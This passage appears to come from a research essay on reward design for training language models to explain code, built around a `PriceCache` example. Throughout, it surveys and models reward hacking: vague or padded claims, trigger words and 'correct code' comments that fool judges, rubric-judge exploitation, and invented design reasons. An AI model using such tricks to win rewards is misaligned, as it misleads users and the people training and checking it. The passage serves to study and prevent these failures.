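Chen, Asai and colleagues found a closer parallel to the vague version of C2. After training on a reward based on VeriScore, Qwen3-8B produced what they call "high-level, trivially true statements". Its score fell from 54.7 to 42.2 on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to compare answers to everyday requests.

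Their preferred reward was 1 if a judge found no contradiction between the whole answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. In biographies, this cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6 but barely changed the number of correct ones, from 8.8 to 8.6. The AlpacaEval score stayed at 53.9. The result depended on a penalty for moving too far from the original model. When the penalty was weak, the answers became short and uninformative. The reward also has the same loophole as exclusion. If a judge compared the explanation of `PriceCache` with test results in this way, the version with the false C2 would score 0 and the vague version could score 1.

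The evidence is mixed. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, report that optimising only for factual accuracy can make answers much shorter. Before reinforcement learning, they trained a model on the most precise of ten answers to each question, and the number of supported claims fell by more than 25%. But when they then used a reward based only on precision, the model averaged 30.0 supported claims, compared with 23.5 for the original model.

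Part of the reason may be their formula, which divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one. A single true claim then scores 1/2 and nine true claims score 9/10, so adding reliable claims raises the score. But a judge preferred the resulting answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. This fell to 36.9% when the researchers added a reward for detail, because the model included true statements that had little to do with the question. Replacing the detail reward with one for relevance raised the figure to 54.4%.

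Amatya and colleagues trained a model with a version of this reward that left out the relevance term and prompted it for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The response was a disclaimer that the model had no information about him, followed by general facts about garden designers. It scored 0.93 out of 1 for factual accuracy. An explanation of `PriceCache` could similarly be padded with trivial claims such as "the class has a field called `map`". Eight such claims would raise its score under exclusion from 1/2 to 9/10.

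These studies all concern factual prose, so applying their results to code explanations is an inference. The effect could be weaker for code, because a model explaining `PriceCache` has the code in front of it and can often correct a mistake by reading more carefully, whereas a model asked about an obscure person may not know the facts. However, programmers already use many words that sound technical but are hard to test, such as "robust", "clean" and "efficient", so vague claims would look natural.

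### Rewarding coverage

The incentive to be vague comes largely from the denominator, which the model can change through its choice of words. One repair is to fix the denominator in advance with a required list of points that the explanation should cover. For `get`, the list might have four points:

- what it returns when the table holds a price
- what happens when `load` finds nothing
- what `get` adds to the table
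- what happens when `load` throws an exception

C1 covers the first point, and only a correct version of C2 would cover the second. The next table compares several rewards. The reward in the last row combines the share of tests passed with the share of points covered, using the same formula as F1@K.

| Reward | False C2 | Vague C2 | Corrected C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes divided by testable claims | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
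| Passes divided by testable claims plus one | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Points covered correctly, out of four | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Precision and coverage combined | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Adding one to the denominator makes the correction worth more than the vague version, but trivial claims would still raise the score. Counting only the points on the list prevents this. Under the combined reward, the vague C2 still scores slightly better than the false one, which seems reasonable because a specific false claim can cause a bug.

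The list must not depend on the explanation it will score. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a factual checklist prepared for each question before training. For code, a model could propose the points and tests could establish the right answers. The list would still miss anything its author overlooked. For example, if nobody thought of two calls overlapping, an explanation that described the double load would get no credit for it in the coverage score.

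A general recall term, such as the one in F1@K, takes less effort because it needs only a target number of claims, but it works less well because trivial claims can meet the target. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding answers only for covering the points in a rubric, without checking precision, made them longer and added unnecessary or false content. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, judges preferred those answers to the original model's only 22.1% of the time. Requiring each part of an answer to be both necessary and correct raised this to 74.1%, with similar coverage.

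### Limits, labels and the question asked

A limit on untestable claims would stop a model from making every claim vague. But the model could still include the vague C2, and it might drop a useful comment about the design to stay within the limit. The right limit also depends on the request, since explaining why the class exists may take several untestable claims and explaining what `get` returns may take none.

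Another measure is to label claims for the reader. The explanation could mark C1 as "tested" and C5 as "not checked", so that a passing test for C1 doesn't make C5 look reliable. The labels don't change the reward, so the incentive to be vague remains, but they would make a growing number of unchecked claims easier to notice. The pipeline has to assign the labels, because if a "not checked" label from the model could exclude a claim from the reward, the model could use it on any claim it was unsure about.

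*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that edits a finished answer by keeping each claim, making it less specific or removing it. The paper measures both the share of remaining claims that have support and how much of the original specificity remains. In one test, refusing to give some answers raised the share of supported claims from 92.3% to 98.3%, but kept only 62.9% of the specificity. Editing individual claims raised the share to 98.7% and kept 93.8% of the specificity. For code explanations, it would be useful to report retained specificity alongside accuracy, since a comparison with the model's explanations before training could reveal a loss of detail that the reward does not measure.

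The most direct fix is to base exclusion on the question rather than the wording of the answer, so that rewording an answer no longer changes whether it counts. "What happens when `load` finds nothing?" has a testable answer, so "handles missing prices gracefully" would score 0 instead of being excluded. "Why did the author choose `ConcurrentHashMap`?" has no testable answer, so the pipeline would exclude any reason the model gave, however precise it sounded.

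This works best when the request is specific. For a general request such as "explain this class", someone first has to break it into questions, which amounts to writing the required list. Some questions, such as "Is it thread-safe?", mix testable and untestable claims. A test can expose the double load, but no set of runs can prove that the class is safe. If the pipeline excluded the whole question, the model could call `PriceCache` thread-safe without losing any reward.

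## Judging untestable claims by means other than tests

If a reward leaves out C5, the model scores no higher for finding the author's real reason. Rewarding accuracy on such claims requires some way other than a test to judge whether they are true. In most pipelines this would be an LLM judge, a language model that grades a claim or a text, because training produces far too many claims for people to read. The judge's accuracy depends on what it is given besides the claim.

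| What the judge receives | Claims it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The code alone | C8, and C3 in small programs | Accepts plausible reasons for C5 and C6, and guesses at C4 |
| Records such as commit messages | C5 and C6 | Takes a nearby problem for the author's reason |
| A rubric, a written list of criteria to apply one by one | C7 and C8, and C3 once someone has picked a meaning | Ignores whatever the list leaves out |
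| Output from analysis tools | C3, C4 and C8 | Reads too much into a clean report |
| A human expert in place of the model | C3, C7 and C8 | Is slow, may disagree with other experts, and seldom knows the author's reasons |

A judge with only the code might notice that `get` reads the table and writes to it in separate steps, which is relevant to C3, or that `computeIfAbsent` is the usual form, which is relevant to C8. The best model that Bayer and colleagues tested missed few data races in short C programs, so judging from code alone can work. C5 is harder to judge this way, because a judge who sees only the code may mistake a good reason for the author's real one.

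Records help with C5 and C6, but a judge can misread them, as Argus did with the complaint about debug logging. One safeguard is to require the judge to quote the sentence it relied on. A program can then confirm that the sentence is in the records, but not that it is about the decision in question.

Tool output has a similar weakness, because a judge could treat a race detector's clean report on `PriceCache` as proof of thread safety.

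Tests can limit the damage from bad judgments. Masud and colleagues describe a method for training code generators that adds a preference score only after the code passes its tests. A reward for explanations could likewise add the judge's score only if every testable claim passes, so credit for C7 could not make up for the false C2.

### The effect of judge errors on the reward

Suppose that 70 of 100 claims are true, and that the judge accepts 90% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones. It accepts 63 true claims and 12 false ones, so 84% of the accepted claims are true. If an accepted claim scores 1 and a rejected claim scores 0, true claims average 0.9 and false ones average 0.4. The gap between them is 0.5, compared with 1 for a perfect judge.

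If a is the share of false claims that the judge accepts and b the share of true claims that it rejects, the gap is

J = 1 − a − b.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such errors, explains why J matters in GRPO. Subtracting the group's average removes the constant part of the error, and the remaining training signal is proportional to J. The 84%, by contrast, depends on how many claims were true. If only 30 of the 100 were true, the same judge would accept 27 true claims and 28 false ones, but J would still be 0.5.

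A trainer who knows a and b can restore the gap by replacing each reward R with

(R − a) / (1 − a − b).

An accepted claim then earns 1.2 and a rejected claim −0.8, so true claims average 1 and false ones 0. Individual rewards are still noisy, and they are more extreme than before. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tests this correction on mathematics problems with artificial random errors. Training with the correction did better than training without it and came close to training with error-free rewards.

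The correction works less well if the judge's error rates differ between kinds of claim. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) argues that a single correction can't fit a checker that is reliable in one language and unreliable in another. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of false claims about the author's reasons but 10% of false claims about thread safety. With equal numbers of each, the average is still 40%. After the correction above, a false reason would get 0.6 on average and a false claim about thread safety would get −0.6. Training would still strongly reward the model for inventing reasons.

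### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the claim is true, and systematic if it also depends on something else, such as the wording. When errors are random, no phrasing helps a false claim more than any other, so over many samples training still favours true claims as long as J is positive. When errors are systematic, training can reinforce phrasing that makes false claims more likely to be accepted.

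A judge might reject every false reason except those that mention lock contention. If 5% of false reasons mention it before training, the judge accepts only that 5% and looks excellent. Training a model against the judge could raise that share to 100%, and the same judge would then accept every false reason.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this kind of effect on sums with decimal numbers. They deliberately added errors to a perfect checker, so they could follow both the reward and the real accuracy while training two small models.

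| Error added to the checker | Effect on real accuracy |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Rose more slowly, but ended at a similar level |
| Rejected correct answers in a certain format | Rose more slowly, but ended at a similar level |
| Accepted wrong answers that were close enough | Stalled at a lower level |
| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalled at a lower level |
| Accepted any answer containing "python" | Fell to almost zero |

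The last two checkers differed only in the word that triggered the error. The model included "Certainly" by putting it at the start of otherwise normal working, but to include "python" it wrote code that nobody ran and made up the output, which earned the reward but made the arithmetic wrong. Wrong rejections did less harm because the model could avoid the rejected format and still give correct answers.

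Egashira and colleagues also found that accuracy could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start, so measuring a judge's error rate once, before training, is not enough.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is more optimistic. Its results are consistent with the theory that errors mainly slow training as long as the reward remains informative, though it acknowledges that model judges' errors are neither uniform nor independent. The two papers are compatible if a judge's errors are hard to trigger on purpose. For C5, the errors are probably not hard to trigger, because a model can add a fashionable technical reason to almost any explanation.

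### Comments that sway judges of code

Language models that judge code make errors of this kind. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked six models whether programs solved a given problem. For each of five programming languages, they used 200 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. They then edited the programs without changing what they did, for example by adding the comment "correct code" or a false description of the task. The table shows results for Java.

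| Judge | Added comment | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 86.5% | 36.7% | 49.8 |
| GPT-4o | "Correct code" | 91.8% | 49.0% | 42.8 |
| GPT-4o | False description | 59.8% | 21.5% | 38.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | 61.7% | 15.2% | 46.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | "Correct code" | 79.3% | 34.5% | 44.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | False description | 43.2% | 13.7% | 29.5 |

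When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the judge, adding the comment "correct code" raised its acceptance of both correct and incorrect programs by almost 20 points and hardly changed the gap between them. Training with this judge would strongly reward adding the comment whether or not the program worked. Asking the judges to write test cases before giving a verdict did not remove the biases. These models are old, and current ones may be much less affected by such simple comments.

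The false descriptions matter for explanations because real code contains outdated comments. A judge that relied on an outdated comment might reject a correct claim about the current code.

Explanations can also include reassurances, such as "I checked this carefully". *Bias in the Loop* (2026) tests whether these sway judges by attaching a confident but flawed justification, or a long self-justifying note, to one of two candidate answers without changing its code. Splitting an explanation into atomic claims offers some protection, because the judge can receive C3 without the surrounding text. The same paper warns that a judge may favour the style of models from its own family, which is a reason to choose a judge from a different family than the model in training.

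### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric replaces one broad question, such as whether an explanation is good, with several narrow ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model on medical and scientific questions:

1. For each question, a language model received a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria that a judge could check one at a time.
2. It labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A pitfall names an error to avoid, and an answer meets the criterion by avoiding it.
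3. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question.
4. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. In the explicit version, it marked each criterion as met (c = 1) or not (c = 0), and the reward was the weighted share, r = Σwⱼcⱼ / Σwⱼ. In the implicit version, it read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1.
5. GRPO used the rewards to update the model.

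A rubric for a question about the thread safety of `PriceCache` might look like this.

| Criterion | Weight | "It is thread-safe" | "Two calls can both load the same price" | No mention of threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that overlapping calls can load a price twice | 1.0 | No | Yes | No |
| States that the class has no data race of its own | 0.7 | No | No | No |
| Suggests `computeIfAbsent` | 0.3 | No | No | No |
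| Avoids an unqualified claim of thread safety | 0.9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 0 | 0.66 | 0.31 |

The unqualified claim scores lower than saying nothing, which scores lower than a useful warning. But this ranking depends on whoever wrote the rubric knowing about the double load. Otherwise, they might have made "It is thread-safe" an essential criterion.

The implicit version did best overall. Compared with a judge that rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric or reference answer, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as whether the response is concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

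A smaller experiment on HealthBench helps to show where the gains came from.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone helped about as much as a rubric alone. This is a problem for C5, because a reference answer about the author's reasons has to be based on a record of those reasons. If a model made up the reference answer, explanations would score higher on the rubric for repeating the model's guess.

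The HealthBench gains also warrant some caution because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation, so the trained model may have learned some of that judge's preferences. This concern applies less to the multiple-choice results.

### Hacking the judge and hacking the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined that possibility in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 was not used in training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

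Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge newly judged an answer to have satisfied and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

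Most of the late gains on medical questions under the weak judge were therefore judging errors. HealthBench scores were consistent with this. The model trained on medical questions with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, credited something the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. All three could easily occur with code. For example, a judge might wrongly accept "concurrent calls need care" for the criterion "states that overlapping calls can load a price twice". The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

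The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require the panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how probable those answers were under its ordinary prompt. This probability closely followed the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them. Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after both had peaked.

Training with the strong judge on medical questions still made answers worse in some respects. The three models on the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

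The likely cause is how the rubrics were weighted. Criteria that required an answer to include something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that required it to be correct or to avoid something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of "include" criteria that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share for the others fell slightly. Answers also became longer and contained more false claims. The evidence for this cause is correlational, and the researchers had not yet tried changing the weights. They also trained only once in each setting.

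None of this work involved code explanations, so the percentages may not carry over, but the same imbalance would be easy to create. A rubric that gave points for mentioning thread safety, speed and the reason for the design would encourage a model to make claims like C3, C4 and C5 even without evidence.

### Readability scores as rewards

For code itself, researchers have already turned readability into a reward. A reward model is a model trained to give a text a score that reflects people's preferences. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, trained reward models for code on five criteria, including readability and maintainability. Much of their data came from GitHub commits that changed a single file for a single purpose, such as improving style. They treated the new version as better than the old one. If the model gives the two versions scores r_new and r_old, it estimates the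 probability that the new one is better as

1 / (1 + exp(r_old − r_new)),

and training makes this probability larger.

The largest Themis model chose the more readable version 87.59% of the time on pairs from other projects, compared with 50% for guessing. Athene-RM-70B, a general reward model, reached 75.45%, while AceCodeRM-32B, which specialises in code, scored 46.36%. Part of Themis's lead may come from the benchmark, because the researchers collected many of the test pairs in the same way as the training data.

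Themis could help judge a claim that one version of `PriceCache` is more readable than another. C7 makes no comparison, so a reward designer would have to decide what score counts as "readable", preferably using ratings from the intended readers. The training data also comes from commits made before March 2019, so the model may give higher scores to code that uses idioms Java programmers have since replaced.

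A checklist is easier to inspect. *Decomposer* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) is a system that turns MIDI files, which store music as individual notes, into programs in a music language called Strudel. A program that lists every note can reproduce the music almost perfectly, but musicians would find it hard to read or edit. *Decomposer* therefore includes a readability reward, in which an LLM judge answers 12 yes-or-no questions about matters such as formatting and the use of chord symbols. Each "yes" adds 1/12 to the readability reward, which has half the weight of accuracy in the total reward.

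The checklist score rose, but a separate language model's readability rankings of the programs were not always consistent with that increase. The table compares GPT-5.5 with the two trained models.

| Music | Program writer | Checklist score | Average rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | GPT-5.5 | 0.39 | 2.76 |
| Synthetic | Decomposer, 4 billion parameters | 0.73 | 3.65 |
| Synthetic | Decomposer, 8 billion parameters | 0.74 | 3.83 |
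| Real | GPT-5.5 | 0.29 | 4.27 |
| Real | Decomposer, 4 billion parameters | 0.70 | 3.13 |
| Real | Decomposer, 8 billion parameters | 0.61 | 4.12 |

On synthetic music, GPT-5.5 ranked above the trained models even though its checklist score was about half theirs. The checklist was used to train those models but not GPT-5.5, so their higher scores may partly reflect its particular criteria. On real music, the trained models did better on both measures. Both measures come from language models, so neither shows what musicians would think. Kim and colleagues also note that a fixed checklist may suit some music badly, since chord symbols are of little use in a piece for drums.

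A model that explains code cannot raise a checklist score by rewriting the code. If `PriceCache` meets 10 of 12 criteria and the designer sets the threshold at 9, C7 earns credit however the model words it. But the model would learn which code passes this checklist, and readers may not find that code clear. BTTF starts from better evidence about what readers find clear, because Wang and Barr fitted it to human ratings.

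### Expert audits

Experts can supply judgments that no record or tool contains, but only for a small sample. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) used about 100 such judgments to build a judge for rewritten search queries. Experts graded each query and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four weighted criteria and checked the judge's scores against held-out expert grades before training. Combining the judge's score with an automatic measure of search quality improved results by up to 6.7% over rewards that only recorded success or failure, although the experiment doesn't isolate how much the experts contributed.

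A check before training can't catch errors that the model learns to trigger later. To catch those, experts can audit a random share q of claims throughout training. If y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, an audited claim earns y/q and an unaudited claim earns 0. The average reward is then

q × (y/q) + (1 − q) × 0 = y,

which is what the claim would earn if experts checked everything. The drawback is noise. With q = 0.05, a true claim earns 20 points one time in twenty and nothing otherwise. For a batch of 1,000 claims, of which 70% are true, the estimated share of true claims would have a standard deviation of about 11.5 percentage points.

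A judge can reduce the noise. Let j be the judge's verdict, also 0 or 1. Each unaudited claim earns j, and each audited claim earns

j + (y − j)/q.

The average is still y, but an audit now changes the reward only if the judge was wrong. The judge in the earlier example errs on 19% of claims, so the standard deviation would fall from 11.5 points to about 6. The audits also measure the judge's error rates, which the correction for a and b needs.

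The selection must be random and unpredictable to the model. A designer can audit some kinds of claim more often than others, for example half of the claims about intent and 2% of the claims about style, as long as each result uses the audit rate q for its own kind of claim. Dividing by the group's spread, as GRPO often does, or capping very large rewards makes the average inexact.

Auditing even a small share of claims can take a long time. If 10,000 explanations contain six untestable claims each, auditing 5% of the claims means 3,000 judgments, or 250 hours at five minutes each. The average is also only as accurate as the experts' judgments. A Java expert can find the double load behind C3, but can judge C5 no better than a model can unless the records or the author supply the reason. For C7, an audit should use several readers.

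### A "no evidence" verdict

A judge that can only accept or reject a claim has to guess when it finds no evidence for or against it. A third verdict, "no evidence", lets the judge report this instead.

*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea to train coding agents on unfinished attempts. A judge scores several attempts at the same task and must cite evidence from each attempt for every criterion. If it cannot tell the attempts apart, or its scores barely differ, the system discards the group and samples a new one. The judge's rewards agreed with the final test results on only about 60–65% of pairs, but the trained agent solved 51.6% of tasks, compared with 49.7% for an agent trained on complete attempts with test results. This suggests that a rough judge can still be useful. However, the researchers built the criteria from test results on earlier attempts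 at the same tasks, and C5 has no such results from which to build criteria.

Discarding a group makes sense if every explanation in it gives an unsupported reason. If only some of them do, the designer has to decide how to score "no evidence". Suppose a supported reason scores 1, a contradicted reason scores −1 and giving no reason scores 0. Suppose also that records give the reason for half of all design choices, and that a model's guess matches the record 60% of the time and otherwise contradicts it. The table compares three ways a model could behave.

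| Points for "no evidence" | Always guesses | Gives only recorded reasons | Gives recorded reasons, and guesses if there are none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.4 | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Any positive reward for a reason nobody can check encourages the model to invent one. If the reward is zero, the model gets the same reward whether it invents a reason or gives none, so training has no direct effect on which it does. A model that cannot see the records would still gain by guessing, because some guesses will match them. A small penalty removes both incentives.

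A penalty suits C5 and C6 because an unrecorded reason is usually a guess. It suits C3 less well, because "no evidence" about thread safety may only mean that the judge had no suitable tool. A penalty would then discourage correct warnings about concurrency, so zero is safer for C3.

The right penalty also depends on how often the judge finds support that isn't there. Argus, for example, reported a need for 36% of the commits where annotators had found none. If a judge wrongly accepted invented reasons that often and returned "no evidence" for the rest, a penalty of 0.4 would be too small, because an invented reason would still earn 0.10 on average. The penalty would have to exceed 0.56 for the model to do better by giving no reason.

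## Replacing an untestable claim with a weaker testable one

A judge that finds no evidence about C3, the claim that `PriceCache` is thread-safe, can only report that it found none. Testing a proxy, a related and measurable claim checked in place of the one in the explanation, may provide more information. One proxy for C3 is "`load` runs once when two calls for the same missing price overlap". Someone then has to work out what the result means for the original claim, which is easy to get wrong.

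### From C3 to a test

For C3, the replacement takes five steps:

1. State the original claim: `get` is thread-safe.
2. Fix its missing terms. "Thread-safe" has several meanings, so choose one, for example that each call to `get` acts as a single step however many threads are calling it.
3. Derive a consequence that a program can check. If calls act as single steps, the second of two calls for a missing item finds the price that the first one stored, so `load` runs only once.
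4. Run the check. The earlier test that holds the first thread inside `load` does this, and it fails because `load` runs twice.
5. Record what the result shows. C3 is false in the chosen sense, and the result leaves open whether the class has a data race.

If the class had used `computeIfAbsent`, the test would have passed. The tester should then record only that `load` ran once when two calls overlapped in this way, because the test would not have shown that the class is thread-safe.

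The second step takes the most judgment. If someone had defined "thread-safe" as "no data race", the third step would have produced a different check, which `PriceCache` would have passed. The pipeline should therefore set the meaning before running any tests, so that nobody can pick the one that gives the better score. It should also choose the meaning readers are likely to have in mind. Someone who asks whether a cache is thread-safe probably wants to know whether threads can share it without problems, which requires more than the absence of data races.

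### Which claim implies the other

Call the original claim O and the proxy Q. What a result shows depends on which of them implies the other.

**O implies Q.** If the check fails, O is false. If it passes, O may still be false, but it becomes more likely. Because Q is true whenever O is,

Pr(O | Q) = Pr(O) / Pr(Q).

Suppose that half of all classes are thread-safe and that all of these pass the check. If a quarter of the unsafe classes also pass, then Pr(Q), the probability that a class passes, is 0.625, and a class that passes has an 80% chance of being thread-safe. If nine in ten of the unsafe classes pass, that chance is only 53%, barely above the 50% before the check.

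**If Q implies O**, passing the test for Q establishes O, but failing it doesn't refute O. For example, if `get` reads, loads and stores in one `computeIfAbsent` call, overlapping calls for a missing price will load it only once, as long as `load` finds a price and nothing else changes the table. A program can check for the single `computeIfAbsent` call by reading the source code. A version that held one lock for the whole of `get` would fail this check but still load the price only once. Q is the stronger claim here, but it may be easier to check.

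**O and Q are only correlated.** Passing or failing a test of Q doesn't settle whether O is true. Masud and colleagues found one such proxy, text-overlap scores, in rewards for code explanations. The correlation can disappear during training if the model learns to raise the score without making its explanations more accurate.

The table gives possible proxies for C3 to C8. Most of the implications hold only under a condition, which the pipeline should record with the result.

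| Claim | Proxy | Which implies the other? | If the proxy holds | If it does not hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3: thread-safe | A race detector reported nothing in these runs | C3 implies the proxy, if "thread-safe" rules out data races and the detector gives no false alarms | C3 stays open | C3 is false |
| C3: thread-safe | `load` runs once when two calls for a missing price overlap | C3 implies the proxy, if "thread-safe" means atomic | C3 stays open | C3 is false in this sense |
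| C4: faster | 16 threads reading stored prices on a named 32-core server finish sooner than with `Collections.synchronizedMap` | C4 implies the proxy, if "faster" means faster in every setting | C4 holds in this setting | C4 is false as a general claim |
| C5: chosen to avoid lock contention | Threads wait less for locks than with a synchronized `HashMap` | Neither | C5 is slightly more plausible | C5 is slightly less plausible |
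| C5: chosen to avoid lock contention | The author's commit message gives this reason for choosing the map | The proxy implies C5, if the message is accurate | C5 has good support | C5 stays open |
| C6: prices meant never to expire | A stored price comes back after a year on the test clock | Neither | C6 stays open | This counts against C6 |
| C7: readable | BTTF scores the class above the median of a named dataset | Neither, but they are correlated | C7 is more plausible | C7 is less plausible |
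| C8: idiomatic | The class passes a named lint rule against `get` followed by `put` | C8 implies the proxy, if the rule matches what experienced Java programmers expect | C8 stays open | C8 is false by that standard |

`PriceCache` should pass one proxy for C3, the race detector's check, but it fails the other. A pipeline that used only the detector would miss the double load.

### Why C6 may have no useful proxy

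The clock test in the table would also pass if the author had forgotten about expiry, and no other test of the class could distinguish forgetting it from leaving it out on purpose. Anyone who has read the class already knows the result, so running the test adds no information about the author.

"Nothing in this class removes a price" is easy to check and may be more useful to a programmer than C6. But it should earn credit only as a claim about behaviour, and the check is no reason to reward a claim that the author intended that behaviour.

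### Rewarding a strong claim for passing a weak check

Suppose the explanation includes the claim that the code is thread-safe, and the pipeline rewards this claim whenever a race detector reports no races. The reward then depends only on the weaker claim that the detector found no races, although the reader sees the stronger one.

Scoring claims about thread safety by whether a race detector reports a race can reward false claims more than true ones. In a hypothetical scoring scheme, a claim of "thread-safe" earns a point if the detector reports nothing, and a claim of "not thread-safe" earns a point if it reports a race. Of 100 classes, 60 are thread-safe, and the detector reports nothing for them. Of the 40 unsafe classes, it reports a race in 10 and nothing in the other 30. Calling all 40 unsafe classes "thread-safe" would therefore earn 30 points, while correctly calling them "not thread-safe"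 would earn 10.

| What the model writes | Points for the 60 safe classes | Points for the 30 unsafe classes with no report | Points for the 10 unsafe classes with a report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "thread-safe" | 60 | 30 | 0 | 90 |
| The truth about each class | 60 | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| "Thread-safe" exactly when the detector reports nothing | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |

A model that always writes "thread-safe" scores higher than one that is always right. A model that learns to predict the detector scores highest, with 100 points, even though 30 of its 100 statements are false. It could earn the same score with no false statements by writing only what the detector reported. Because both wordings earn the same reward, the reward doesn't favour the accurate one. If another part of the reward favours short or confident explanations, training will push the model towards "thread-safe".

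The same problem arises if the pipeline rewrites the claim only for scoring. A test writer might change "thread-safe" to "no race in these runs", confirm this, and credit an explanation that still contains "thread-safe". A pipeline should compare the tested claim with the sentence the reader will see, and withhold credit if the sentence is stronger.

### Stating the weaker claim in the explanation

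The pipeline could instead require the explanation to state the weaker claim. "It is thread-safe" might become "a race detector reported nothing in 200 runs in which two threads requested the same missing item". This is accurate if the runs took place as described, but it uses 17 words instead of 3 and doesn't establish whether threads can safely share the cache. Some readers will still assume they can.

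A model can also keep weakening a claim until it is almost certain to pass. "The class compiles" is more likely to pass than the claim about the race detector, yet both would earn full credit if every true claim counted equally. One remedy is to choose the check before the model answers, based on the user's question. Another is to favour checks that fail on deliberately broken versions of the class, as Le-Anh and colleagues required of assertions.

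The weaker wording is most useful when the check fails. One run is then enough to support a short, precise warning about a real problem, such as "Two overlapping calls can both load a missing price." When a check passes, an accurate sentence usually has to describe the test conditions.

### Keeping the strong claim and attaching its limits

The explanation could also keep a strong claim and add the conditions it depends on, for example "`PriceCache` has no data race, provided that `load` and `Price` have none". The reader learns more from this than from a detector report, and it is still short.

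The hypothesis trees proposed by Murphy and colleagues show one way to find the conditions. The agent breaks a claim C into subclaims C₁ to Cₙ that would together establish it:

(C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₙ) ⇒ C.

The implication runs from the checkable claims to the original claim, C, whereas with a race detector it runs the other way. If every subclaim holds and the implication is valid, C is established. The user can trace how doubt about any unchecked subclaim affects the whole argument.

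In one money-laundering example, the program's explanations must not be accusatory or speculative. No test can settle this directly. The sample argument splits the requirement into two claims: that the program can output only seven particular phrases, and that none of the seven is accusatory or speculative. Software can verify the first claim from the source code. The user still has to judge the second, but that means reading seven phrases instead of reviewing every possible output.

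If C3 is read as a claim about data races, its subclaims could be that `ConcurrentHashMap` synchronises its own operations, that the `map` field never changes, and that `load` and `Price` have no data races. Java's documentation supports the first, and the source code supports the second. The third depends on code that the example doesn't show, so it becomes the condition in the sentence above.

A reward for this format has to score the attached evidence as well as the claim. A program can check a statement such as "200 runs" against the test log. The main claim should earn full credit only if the subclaims imply it and the explanation lists every condition that remains unchecked. Otherwise, the model could earn full credit by attaching a true but irrelevant test result to an unsupported claim.

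This approach gives a useful answer and describes the evidence accurately, so it seems better than hiding the weaker check or replacing the answer with it. It works best when there are only a few conditions. If there are ten, readers may skip them and remember only the main claim, which would mislead them much as an unqualified explanation would. Putting the most important condition in the same sentence as the claim should help, though this needs testing with readers.

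### What happens when training targets a proxy

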